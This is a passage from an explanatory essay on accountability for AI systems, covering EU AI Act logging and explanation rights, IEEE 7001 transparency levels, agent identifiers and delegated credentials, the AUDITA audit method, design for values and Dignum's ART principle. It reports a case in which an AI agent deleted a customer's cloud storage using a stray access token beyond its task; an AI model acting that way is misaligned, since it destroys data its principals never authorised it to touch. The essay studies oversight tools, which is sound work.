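Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The law lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the names of the people who verified it. Recording the names is sensible because a wrongly arrested person can then know whom to question.

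Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. The woman's tumour was discovered after ten months. Rules on medical records may protect her, but a company that keeps logs for only six months could delete the evidence of a harm that takes longer to appear.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* explains that providers must make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions have to cover such things as accuracy, known risks and the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Article 13 can therefore shift responsibility to deployers, because a deployer who has read that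 a system often fails on a certain type of case can no longer claim not to have known.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisations, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and welfare, and excludes critical infrastructure, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes. It would probably not help the woman with the tumour, because software that reads scans usually counts as high-risk under medical device rules instead, nor would it help the daughter of the man the taxi hit.

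Most of these provisions have yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 13 and 14 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance, so a welfare office running something like SyRI could be among the last to comply. Suppliers also lack detailed technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

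European data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the information and weigh her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

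### Transparency in levels

The engineering body IEEE published its standard 7001 in 2022 to make transparency something engineers can specify and test. It sets separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other experts who advise in disputes. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example scenarios |
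| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs |

The driver whose car handed back control one second before it hit a barrier would have benefited most from level 4, because she could have asked beforehand what the car would do if the lane markings ended. Level 3 would have given her an explanation only after the crash.

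Separate scales for different audiences make it harder for a company to call a product transparent when it serves only one of them. A robot could give its owner appealing explanations but keep no record that an investigator could use. A higher level is better only if the explanations are true. An accurate leaflet about a model's error rate is level 1 material, but it may serve a user better than a constant commentary that leaves out the real reasons for the model's decisions.

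### Knowing which agent acted, and for whom

When PocketOS's agent ordered the deletion, Railway received a valid command with a valid access token. The token showed which account the command came from, but not that an AI agent had sent it or what the customer had asked the agent to do. Researchers have proposed three tools that would provide more of this information.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows which agent is acting. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that the label could also carry information about the underlying model and the people responsible for the agent. A cloud host that sees this label could require confirmation before deleting anything.

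A record of delegated authority shows who gave the agent its task and what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user would issue a signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and states the limits of the agent's permission. PocketOS's credential might have allowed the agent to change the test environment until 6 p.m. but not to delete storage. If Railway had required such a credential, the stray token alone would not have been enough to delete the storage.

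An activity log records what the agent received and did. An investigator can use the log and the credential to tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions or the user granted too many. In the first case she would question the developer and the host that accepted the command, and in the second she would start with the user.

None of these tools shows why an agent acted, and each has drawbacks. A full log of an assistant that reads email contains other people's private messages. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer to commit fraud will not label it honestly. Services can refuse unlabelled agents, but only if they can reliably recognise them.

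### An audit that divides up causes

Ordinary logs are poor evidence in a dispute because a company that fears liability may be able to edit its own. *AUDITA* proposes a record that no party can change undetected, and a method for using that record to determine who caused what.

All agents, robot controllers and human supervisors in the system sign every message they send. Each message includes an instruction, its intended effect and references to the earlier messages it responds to. At regular intervals, software computes a short code from all the messages so far and gives it to every party. If anyone later alters or deletes one of those messages, the record will no longer match the code.

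After an accident, AUDITA first discards commands that never took effect. It then uses a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure to identify which of the remaining acts and omissions would have had to change to prevent the harm. Suppose two planning agents each send a robot across a walkway, and either robot alone would have injured the worker there. Both commands would have to change to prevent the injury, so each scores 1/2. If a supervising agent could have halted both robots but didn't, that omission scores 1. The system checks each finding by rerunning the events without the supposed cause.

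AUDITA compares each participant's conduct with duties registered in advance, because causing harm is not enough for an adverse finding. It reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in a negligence case. An agent that faithfully passed on a bad instruction counts as involved but not at fault.

The tests used two kinds of simulated failure. In the first, teams of language models solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers planted faults. Error is the distance between the responsibility scores a method reports and the correct scores, so 0 is perfect. AUDITA's error was 0.159 without access to the right answers. A language model asked to identify the source of the failure had an error of 0.589. The best rival method had an error of 0.223, although it did better than AUDITA when the team used the weakest model.

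The second test used more than 1,000 robot accidents modelled on patterns in 42 public accident reports, and AUDITA's error was 0. The correct scores came from the same theory of responsibility that AUDITA applies, so the result shows that the software calculates correctly, but not that a court or a victim would agree with the theory.

Two other results matter more for accountability. On 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA blamed no one, while the language model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". A company that asks a chatbot to investigate its accidents may therefore end up blaming someone who was not at fault. In a separate test, forged entries in unsigned logs led to an innocent party being blamed in all 450 attempts, but forgeries did not change the verdict when log entries needed valid signatures.

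The method works best when investigators can rerun the same models exactly, which customers of a commercial AI service often cannot do. In *AUDITA*'s tests, a reduced version given ordinary logs that could not be rerun named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the language model judges. The method also misses anything that happens outside the recorded channel. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, it missed some of the responsibility but did not attribute responsibility to the wrong party as a result. The researchers have not yet tried it on physical robots or in a working business.

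The verdicts also depend heavily on who writes the duties. When the researchers changed only the registered standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. If Railway's only registered duty had been to carry out valid commands, AUDITA would have cleared it despite its decision to make deletions immediate. An agent's breach also doesn't settle which person deserves blame, since somebody chose the agent, its permissions and its duties. An investigator would also need a record of those choices and who made them.

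## Designing technology for values

Design for values is a family of methods in which designers state the moral values a product should serve and turn them into technical and organisational requirements from the start. Without this, accident investigators often have to infer what a system's makers cared about from what they built. If the designers record their choices, anyone the product later harms can find out who made each one and ask for the reasons.

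### Choices that already favour some values

The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* argues that designers cannot avoid choosing between values. A company that makes a cheap device lets more people afford it but may have to give up some quality, whether or not anyone there thinks of this as a moral choice. The chapter is responding to the view that technology is neutral until somebody uses it, as reflected in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people."

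In his lecture slides *Design for values*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives the example of voting computers in the Netherlands. The machines did not guarantee a secret ballot, and nobody could check the count independently, so even an honest official could not have proved to a losing candidate that the count was right. A judge barred the existing models in 2007.

Critics object that the way people use a technology determines which values it serves. For example, when light bulbs became more efficient, people installed more lamps, so they saved less energy than expected. Van de Poel (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Design for values*, accepts part of this objection but points out that design still determines what users are able to do. When Uber's engineers programmed the one-second pause, they put avoiding false alarms ahead of braking early, even if they saw the pause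 as a purely technical fix. Engineers therefore have a poor excuse if they say they only built a system whose design made harm likely.

### From Washington to Delft

Batya Friedman, of the University of Washington, and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the late 1980s. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes its three kinds of investigation (empirical, conceptual and technical), which designers can carry out in any order and repeat.

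For the driverless taxi, designers would use the empirical investigation to find out whom the taxi affects and what those people care about. Passengers are direct stakeholders because they use the taxi. The man carrying the mirror is an indirect stakeholder because he never used the taxi but it broke his hip. In the conceptual investigation, designers would ask what "safe" should mean, for example whether fewer injuries overall could justify more danger to pedestrians. In the technical investigation, they would examine how existing sensors handle reflections, and what a second type of sensor or a lower speed would achieve.

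Friedman's group also listed thirteen values that matter for information systems, including privacy, freedom from bias and accountability. Some critics would rather ask stakeholders which values matter than start from a list. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend doing both for AI, because a list can omit values that matter locally and interviewers can overlook some stakeholders.

At Delft University of Technology, "design for values" became an umbrella term for this and similar methods. Its leading figures are van de Poel and Jeroen van den Hoven, who also helped define the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Van de Poel stresses that values are what people have good reason to care about, which may differ from what they do care about. For example, some people want to treat other races worse, but that gives a designer no reason to help them do it. Dignum's *Responsible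 Autonomy* (2017) recommended the Delft approach for AI systems, alongside her principle of Accountability, Responsibility and Transparency.

### The value hierarchy

Van de Poel's main tool is the value hierarchy, which has three levels. Values are at the top. Norms, in the middle, state what respecting a value involves in a particular setting. Requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough for an engineer to implement and an inspector to check.

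His best-known example is housing for laying hens. Farmers originally wanted battery cages to produce eggs cheaply. When animal welfare became a public concern, scientists who study animal behaviour helped identify what hens need, and governments turned those needs into rules. The table shows one branch of this hierarchy, with figures from the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). It also shows a hierarchy that Railway might have drawn up before an AI agent deleted PocketOS's data.

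| Level | Laying hens | Cloud storage |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Animal welfare | Security of customers' data |
| Norm | A hen should have enough living space | Customers should be able to undo a mistaken deletion |
| Requirement | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area | Hold every deletion for 48 hours, whether a person or a program orders it |

Moving down the hierarchy takes judgement, because nobody can deduce 450 cm² (about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper) from the idea of animal welfare. The legal minimum in the UK is now 750 cm² of cage per hen, according to the RSPCA's *Laying hen standards comparison*. The value and the norm are the same, but legislators changed their minds about how much space is enough.

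Each requirement serves a norm, and each norm serves a value. Tracing a requirement back to its norm and value can reveal that the requirement is too narrow. If Railway's engineers had asked why its dashboard delayed deletions, they would probably have said that the delay let customers recover from mistakes. That reason applies equally to deletions by a program.

Van de Poel gives two tests for whether designers have interpreted a value adequately. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be enough to satisfy it. If the value is hen welfare, requiring only a large cage fails the second test, because hens need somewhere to lay as well as room to move.

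The Delft institute's article proposes a fourth level, between values and norms, for defining the value. Animal welfare could mean being able to behave naturally or being free of stress, and these definitions might lead to different cage designs. Van de Poel makes a similar point about privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible. If it means control, the app should ask permission and let users change their minds. If it means sharing information only where people would find it appropriate, the app might share data with a doctor but never with an employer.

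### When a system keeps learning

Unlike a technology with a fixed design, a system that learns in use may drift away from the values its designers had in mind. Umbrello and van de Poel say that such a system can "disembody" those values. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to choose which returns to investigate. To prevent bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can reveal it indirectly. The network may still learn to be biased, and inspecting it may not reveal the bias.

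Suppose builders and shopkeepers both cheat on 10% of returns, and the office checks 600 builders and 400 shopkeepers. It finds about 60 builders and 40 shopkeepers cheating. If the network learns from these totals instead of the rate per check, it will select more builders next year, and the office will find even more cheats among them. If many of the builders are migrants, the network will select more and more migrants, although nobody gave it their ethnicity.

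Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the network to choose fairly as well as to find fraud. They also distinguish values that a design should promote as much as possible from values it must respect as limits. Catching fraud is a value to promote, but if avoiding discrimination is a limit, the office may not discriminate even if that would catch more fraud.

One proposal is to extend value sensitive design over the system's whole life, because nobody can foresee everything a network will learn. Designers would start with small trials, expand them gradually, as researchers do with new drugs, and redesign the system if it went wrong. They would also have to watch how people behave. A Covid-tracing app designed to be voluntary can become compulsory in practice when employers demand it. The app can also make people feel safe enough to take more risks.

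Monitoring makes it harder for a deployer to plead ignorance, because the deployer either sees the problem or has to explain why it wasn't looking. But monitoring can also bring values into conflict. The tax office cannot easily check whether it is investigating too many migrants unless it records who is a migrant, which is the information the system's designers removed. A separate auditor could hold that data instead, but taxpayers would then have to trust the auditor with it.

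### Checking a system from outside

Dignum also helped develop the glass-box method, a way to monitor systems whose workings nobody can see. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) divides the method into two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate values into norms, and then into limits on the system's inputs and outputs. They record each step as a statement that one thing counts as another in a given context. In the observation stage, they check whether the system stays within those limits. They don't need to look inside, so they can check a neural network the same way as a program with hand-written rules.

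Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. They do not claim that the norms in this example are the best ones.

| Value | Possible norm | What an observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between bank and customer | Lend if monthly payments are below 30% of expected income | Whether the system refuses anyone below 30% |
| Fairness between customers | Treat similar applicants alike | Whether people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 and loans within $5,000 of each other, get the same decision |
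| Privacy | Ask only for what customers already tell the tax agency | Which data enter the system |

Even these simple limits can conflict. Suppose three applicants in the same age bracket want identical loans costing $900 a month. The first earns $3,050 a month and would spend 29.5% of her income on payments, so the bank must lend to her. The second earns $2,950 and would spend 30.5%, so the first norm doesn't require the bank to lend to him. But he earns only $100 less than the first applicant, so he must get the same decision. The third earns $2,850 and must be treated like the second. With enough applicants, the bank would end up lending to people who plainly couldn't repay. It could use fixed income bands instead, but two people with almost the same income might then get different decisions because they fell on either side of a boundary. Writing the limits down at least lets someone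 find such problems before the bank relies on the limits.

Limits can also be too tight or too loose. If mortgage interest may never exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate, a lender can charge up to 6% when that rate is 4%, but no interest at all when it is zero. A cap set two percentage points above the central bank's rate would still work at zero, but Aler Tubella and colleagues think it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

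The glass box makes it easier to know whom to question. If the system refuses someone whom the limits protect, the bank has to explain why it did not catch the error. If the system harms someone while staying within its limits, whoever set the limits has to defend them. But a rejected applicant can't learn from this method why the system refused her, and it doesn't protect against harms nobody thought to write a limit for, such as the taxi's mistake about the mirror. The paper only sketches the method and leaves building a working version to later research.

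### Finding gaps before writing the software

Limits on a system's behaviour do not ensure that anyone can be held accountable for it. Mao and colleagues propose a method for finding responsibility gaps before a system is built. An analyst first classifies the system as one of four types, based on how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. The analyst then assigns each person one of five common roles, such as reviewer or auditor, based on their authority and duties. A table lists the likely gap for each of the 20 combinations of system type and role, and the analyst writes requirements to close the gaps that apply.

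In their example, a law firm uses software that suggests changes to contracts but cannot clearly show the legal basis for them. A paralegal has to approve changes that she has no good way to verify, and a senior lawyer supervises a process in which nobody clearly takes responsibility for the result. The method produces four requirements:

- The software must show its sources, its confidence and a summary of its reasons for each change.
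- The paralegal must verify that evidence supports each change.
- The software must keep detailed logs.
- The senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

These are sensible, but the second could make the paralegal's position worse. She now has a written duty to verify every change, with no guarantee that she will have the time. The method allows analysts to consider workload, but this example leaves it out. The software's summary may also misstate its reasons, so she needs to check the sources themselves.

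Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant wrote requirements for two hospital systems, one that helps doctors plan treatment and one that writes to patients after they go home. They used a standard method for one system and the new method for the other. Two experts then scored the documents from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one.

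| Quality of the requirements | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Visible links between gaps and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance to the expected format | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable reasoning from step to step | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The new method seems to have helped people organise their requirements more than it helped them think of new ones. It took only about a minute and a half longer on average. But participants always used it second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also said they preferred it, though the questionnaire asked how much they agreed that it was better, which may have encouraged them to agree.

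### Whether the method changes outcomes

Nobody built the hospital systems, so the experiment could not show whether they would help doctors catch more errors or reduce harm to patients. More broadly, Van de Poel concedes that there are few good examples of designers applying such methods to several values from start to finish, followed by a systematic evaluation. He adds that there is still no good way to confirm that a finished design embodies its designers' intended values.

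In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues describe using value sensitive design on a robot for the farming and food sector. The method led the technical researchers to think more broadly about non-technical requirements. But the study also found five factors that limited the method's usefulness, including a lack of clarity about what to do when values conflict. This is evidence that the method can change what designers think about, which is only a first step towards changing their products.

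There is much better evidence that design choices themselves affect outcomes. In Volvo's simulations of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, the emergency braking that Uber had disabled prevented most of the collisions. But the simulations don't show that a formal method for discussing values would have led Uber to leave the braking on.

A model designed to be fair can still be biased in practice. Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and tried hard to make it fair. When early tests showed bias against some groups, the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased against different groups, and the city abandoned it. The pilot probably prevented harm, because it used real applications and the city was willing to stop.

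In a proper test of design for values, many teams would design the same product in the same amount of time, and half of them, chosen at random, would use the method. Testers who did not know which teams had used it would then look for harmful failures in the finished products. Until somebody runs such a test, the better argument for the method is that it leaves a record of who decided what, which helps people hold designers accountable even if the products are no safer.

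### Whose values, and what to do when they conflict

Someone has to choose the values, and van de Poel considers five possible sources in his slides. Designers have blind spots, and their products affect many other people. Stakeholders disagree, and some of what they want has no moral weight. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory. An official list, such as the one from the European Union's expert group on AI, may reflect a consensus but is too general for a particular product. An AI system could ask people about their values, but it would still need a way to tell which of those values matter morally.

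He recommends combining these sources and thinks people who disagree about values may still agree on what counts as a good argument. This may be enough for a team that wants to design well, but it does not settle who has the final say. If stakeholders negotiate, the powerful ones may get their way, and future generations cannot take part. For systems that people cannot avoid, such as those that decide on welfare, elected bodies have a better claim to decide than a design team.

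The people affected may also object to building the system at all. An audience member at van de Poel's lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that this was an important moral question but said his approach does not cover it. In Amsterdam, a council that represents welfare recipients opposed Smart Check altogether, so improving the model would not have answered its objection.

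People can agree on a list of values and still find that those values conflict. Van de Poel's example is NarxCare, American software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A patient called Kathryn could not get opioids because of her high score, which probably reflected medicine for her pets. A system that explained its scores might have exposed the mistake, but it might also have revealed private information. His slides compare three imaginary designs by scoring each on privacy, with a weight of 3, and explainability, with a weight of 2.

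| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Design A has the highest weighted total, but C would win if both values counted equally. If the team instead required a score of at least 3 on each value, only B would pass, even though it has the lowest weighted total. The result is less objective than it looks, because it depends on a judgement that somebody made before doing the arithmetic.

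Van de Poel describes two other ways to deal with such a conflict. A team can reinterpret the values. For example, privacy may rule out a useful explanation if it means keeping all personal data secret, but not necessarily if it means using data only with the patient's consent. The team can also look for a new design that serves both values better, such as one that shows the reasons for a score only to the patient and her doctor. Reinterpretation can become an excuse for weakening a value until the conflict disappears, and a better design may not exist. If the team writes down which approach it took and why, someone like Kathryn at least has a decision to challenge.

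### Checklists and commercial pressure

Turning values into requirements can encourage people to satisfy the requirements and forget the values. A farmer could give each hen exactly 450 cm², pass every inspection and still keep her in a space too small to spread her wings. A precise requirement can also give a bad choice more authority. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes a different "Glassbox" method based on explicit probabilities, warns that institutions may trust a structured, auditable record more than a language model's bare answer. A poor choice by the experts who set up the structure would then do more damage.

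The remedy is for designers to keep working back up the hierarchy, checking whether each requirement still serves its value. This takes time and may lead to expensive changes, so companies have little reason to do it. Umbrello and van de Poel warn of "ethical white-washing", in which companies use good causes to legitimise AI that violates basic ethical principles, and say it is already visible on some large companies' websites.

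Even a sincere company may be unable to afford the better design if its competitors don't adopt it too. A henhouse with 4,500 square metres of cage floor holds 100,000 hens at 450 cm² each, but only 60,000 at 750 cm². A farmer who made that change alone would have 40% fewer hens to compete with. If the law requires every farmer to make it, she no longer has to choose between treating her hens better and staying in business, at least if imported eggs have to meet the same standard.

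A law like this works best when inspectors can measure what it requires. They can check the size of a hen's cage with a tape measure, but checking whether a person can effectively oversee an AI system is much harder. A regulator could require tests with planted errors, like those for baggage screeners, but someone would still have to decide what share of the errors reviewers must catch, just as legislators had to decide how much space a hen needs.

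## The principle of Accountability, Responsibility and Transparency

Virginia Dignum proposed the principle of Accountability, Responsibility and Transparency (ART) as a way to apply design for values to AI. She is a computer scientist who directed the Delft Design for Values Institute and now works at Umeå University in Sweden. She set out ART in *Responsible Autonomy* in June 2017 and presented it at the AI for Good summit in Geneva the same month. She developed it in an article for the journal of ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, and then in a book, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2019).

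### What the three words mean

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum's 2017 journal article, defines all three principles in full. Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to users and others who interact with a system. It requires that people can derive each decision from the algorithm that made it, and that the system represents the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and to know how people govern its data. Responsibility covers both the role of people and the system's ability to answer for its decisions and detect errors.

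This definition of accountability does not require anyone to face consequences, as Bovens's does. A company could meet it with a good explanation alone.

Dignum starts from three properties that AI researchers use to describe autonomous systems: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, a 2018 conference paper (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues), matches one part of ART to each. Accountability goes with interactivity, because people who deal with a robot need to know why it acted as it did. Responsibility goes with autonomy, because someone has to decide when a person takes charge. Transparency goes with adaptability, because people need to see how a robot that learns has changed. The matches are loose, because secrecy can make a system opaque even if it never learns.

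Dignum's texts differ on whether a machine can be accountable or responsible. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Three Principles on Which AI Development Should Be Based* (2017), she said in Geneva that systems should be accountable and that people are responsible for them. In *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an ITU blog post from about the same time, she wrote that a self-driving car "is not accountable, it is an artefact", although it represents the people who built, permitted and own it.

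| Text | What is accountable | Who or what is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| *Responsible Autonomy* | Depends on how the system takes decisions | A chain of people, but in some cases the machine |
| Geneva summit | Systems | People |
| Journal article | Systems, by explaining their decisions | People, and systems that can answer for decisions and notice errors |
| Robot paper | Robots, by explaining their decisions | People, though robots must notice errors and ask for help |
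| Blog post | Not the car, which represents the people behind it | People, and systems that can answer for decisions and notice errors |

Her position went back and forth. The journal article lists the car itself among the candidates for blame if a self-driving car hurts a pedestrian. The blog post leaves the car off this list, but the Delft Design for Values Institute's *The ART of AI Design* (2018) includes it again.

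By 2019 Dignum had put the emphasis on people. *Book Review* (Yorke-Smith, 2020) quotes her book as saying that responsible AI is about "our own role", not the characteristics of AI systems. In her slides, Dignum (2019) lists a machine's ability to reason about ethics separately from ART, which she treats as a matter of how people design the system.

The robot paper has the most useful account of the machine's remaining role. It holds that robots are "neither ethically nor legally responsible", but that a robot should detect when it can no longer decide well and pass the responsibility "token" to its user, with enough information about why. The car that handed back control one second before a barrier passed the token too late for the driver to act.

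Dignum's later emphasis on people is the better view. If a system can be accountable, its owner has an excuse not to answer for the system's decisions, which is roughly what Air Canada tried with its chatbot.

### Four ways of taking a decision

*Responsible Autonomy* describes four ways an autonomous system might deal with a moral decision. Dignum assigns accountability and responsibility differently in each.

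| Way of deciding | Example | Where accountability and responsibility go |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person supervises an autopilot, or a "guardian angel" system supervises a person | To the user |
| Regulation of the environment | A smart highway controls the vehicles on it, so they never face a moral choice | To institutions |
| Artificial moral agent | A system weighs moral values itself and explains its choice in moral terms | To the system, at least in part |
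| Random choice | A system facing two bad options picks one by chance | To no one |

Human control is fair to the user only if she can exercise it. Dignum requires the system to keep her aware of the situation and explain itself in real time. Without this support, giving her all the responsibility creates a moral crumple zone.

When the environment constrains what the system can do, people can do the moral reasoning in advance, when they have time to debate it. Railway made this kind of change when it began delaying every deletion, whether a person or software ordered it. An institution can then be held accountable for the rule, but only for dangers that someone anticipated.

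Somebody still has to choose an artificial moral agent's values, even though the agent seems to take the decision away from people. Dignum notes that a car that prioritizes pleasure is more likely to protect its passenger, while one that prioritizes benevolence may protect the pedestrian. She warns that asking the public which they prefer does not settle the matter, because people may accept something that is morally wrong.

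The case for random choice is that if both options are wrong, it may be best not to choose deliberately. Dignum concludes too quickly that this makes both accountability and responsibility impossible. Someone decided to use a lottery and which options to include in it, and that person can answer for both decisions. A hospital that published the rules of a fair draw might even find its decision easier to defend than one made by an opaque model.

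### Responsible but not accountable

Dignum seems to contradict herself about the artificial moral agent. In the text she calls the algorithmic approach "not accountable but responsible", because people can point to the machine as the cause of a decision even if its learning algorithm cannot explain that decision. She contrasts this with chief executives who have claimed to be accountable for business decisions but not responsible for fraud. Yet her table comparing the approaches describes the same kind of system as accountable "by explanation" and responsible "by deliberation".

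The most likely explanation is that the text describes the learning systems of 2017, while the table describes what a finished moral agent could do. Dignum defines such an agent as one that can explain itself in moral terms, so a system that can't do this does not yet qualify.

That removes the contradiction about explanation, but both words have also changed meaning. "Responsible" means only being the cause in the text, but having deliberated in the table. The text connects accountability with answerability, blameworthiness and liability, but an explanation provides only answerability, and perhaps not all of it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that a machine can at best give the causal history of its action, not a moral justification for it.

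On either reading, the table makes no person answerable for a decision the machine makes. An organisation that followed it literally could buy a system that explains its decisions well and consider itself accountable. Dignum's own demand is for a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer and developer. That demand rules this out and is a better guide for designers than the table.

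### A program that stops welfare payments

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 60,000 households. Every month a program compares what claimants say they earn with employers' payroll records, and stops payments to anyone who seems to earn too much. It flags about 600 people a month. In a trial, one flag in ten was wrong, so about 60 people a month would lose money they are entitled to. The program's first version stops payments the same day and sends a letter saying only that the claimant is no longer eligible.

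The city decides to redesign the program using ART. According to Dignum's 2018 slides from Umeå University, a design must be socially accepted, ethically acceptable and legally allowed. To find out what people would accept, the city could use a method from the robot paper. Claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers would rank the possible designs, list the values each design serves or harms, explain their reasons to one another and then rank the designs again. Dignum and colleagues caution that taking part does not guarantee a moral result. A majority might vote to cut people off without warning, so the elected council has to check the outcome against the law and claimants' rights.

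The designers then work down a value hierarchy, from each letter of ART to norms and from norms to requirements.

| Letter | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Claimants should know why a payment will stop and be able to object | Send a notice ten working days ahead, naming the record and the rule. A caseworker answers any objection with reasons within five working days |
| Accountability | Someone outside the office should be able to judge it | An ombudsman receives monthly counts of suspensions and reversals, can question the head of benefits, and can order the program off |
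| Responsibility | One person should answer for using the program | The head of benefits signs off every version, with its trial results attached |
| Responsibility | Whoever hears an objection should be able to act on it | Any caseworker can restore a payment the same day without a manager's approval |
| Transparency | An outsider should be able to reconstruct any suspension | Log the program's version, the records compared, the rule applied, the time and the caseworker, and keep the log for five years |

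Testers can check all of this. For example, they could pose as 20 claimants who object to a notice, count how many get a reply within five working days, and compare the reasons in each reply with the log. They need the log because an explanation that a language model wrote afterwards might not give the real reasons for the decision.

The city adds a constraint of the kind Dignum calls regulation. The payment software cannot stop a payment while an objection is open, so the claimant still gets her money if the office is slow. Suppose 150 people object each month and 50 of them are right. The other 100 receive benefit for up to seven more days. At €600 a month, that is up to about €140 each, or €14,000 a month for the city to recover. The council has to decide whether protecting the 50 is worth that amount.

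The caseworkers also need time. At 20 minutes each, 150 objections a month take 50 hours. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes design rules by Baldoni and colleagues that could help. Under these rules, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and before accepting one it may state what resources it needs. If the caseworkers ask for 50 hours and get 20, the manager who refused them should answer for the rushed replies. The rules are harsher on an agent that asks for too little, because it has declared that an impossible goal can be met. That may suit software, but it would be unfair to a new caseworker who had no way of knowing how long the work would take.

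### One wrongful suspension

Rosa is a cleaner who earns €900 a month and receives €600 in housing benefit. A clerk at the cleaning company enters Rosa's tax number for another worker, who earns €2,400. The program adds the two wages together and calculates that her income is over the limit. It sends a notice to her old address. She does not object, so after ten working days the benefit stops, and she finds out when her rent payment bounces.

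Rosa phones the office. The caseworker opens the log and sees two payroll records with the same tax number but different dates of birth. He restores her payment that afternoon and sends her the missing €600. Two days later she receives a letter explaining the mistake. The head of benefits searches the log for other records with conflicting dates of birth, finds 11 more people affected and restores their payments too. The next version compares dates of birth before adding up wages.

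Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect when a public service fails. In Rosa's case, restoring her money is redress, refunding the €50 that her landlord charged for late rent is compensation, and the new check on dates of birth is a guarantee against repetition. The fourth remedy, a sanction, would be fair only if someone was at fault.

The gap in moral accountability closes because Rosa learns what happened, though late, from someone who can explain it and who had the power to put it right. The office sent the required notice but did not meet the norm behind that requirement, which is that claimants should know why a payment will stop. It should therefore change the requirement, for example by adding that it must phone anyone who has not replied before it stops their payments.

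Public accountability depends on the ombudsman. Cranefield and Oren report the political scientist Jonathan Fox's finding that transparency does not necessarily produce accountability. Besides having access to information, people must be able to demand answers, and accountability is complete only when someone can impose sanctions or compensation. According to the University of Edinburgh's slides on ART, *The ART Principles*, Amsterdam published 58 pages explaining its automated parking control. A driver who is wrongly fined may need one sentence of explanation and someone who can cancel the fine. If the city published its monthly counts but the ombudsman could not question anyone or switch the program off, there would still be transparency without accountability.

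ART narrows the gap in active responsibility by assigning someone to look for the other 11 people. It cannot make her do the job well, but if she neglects it, the record will show that the job was hers.

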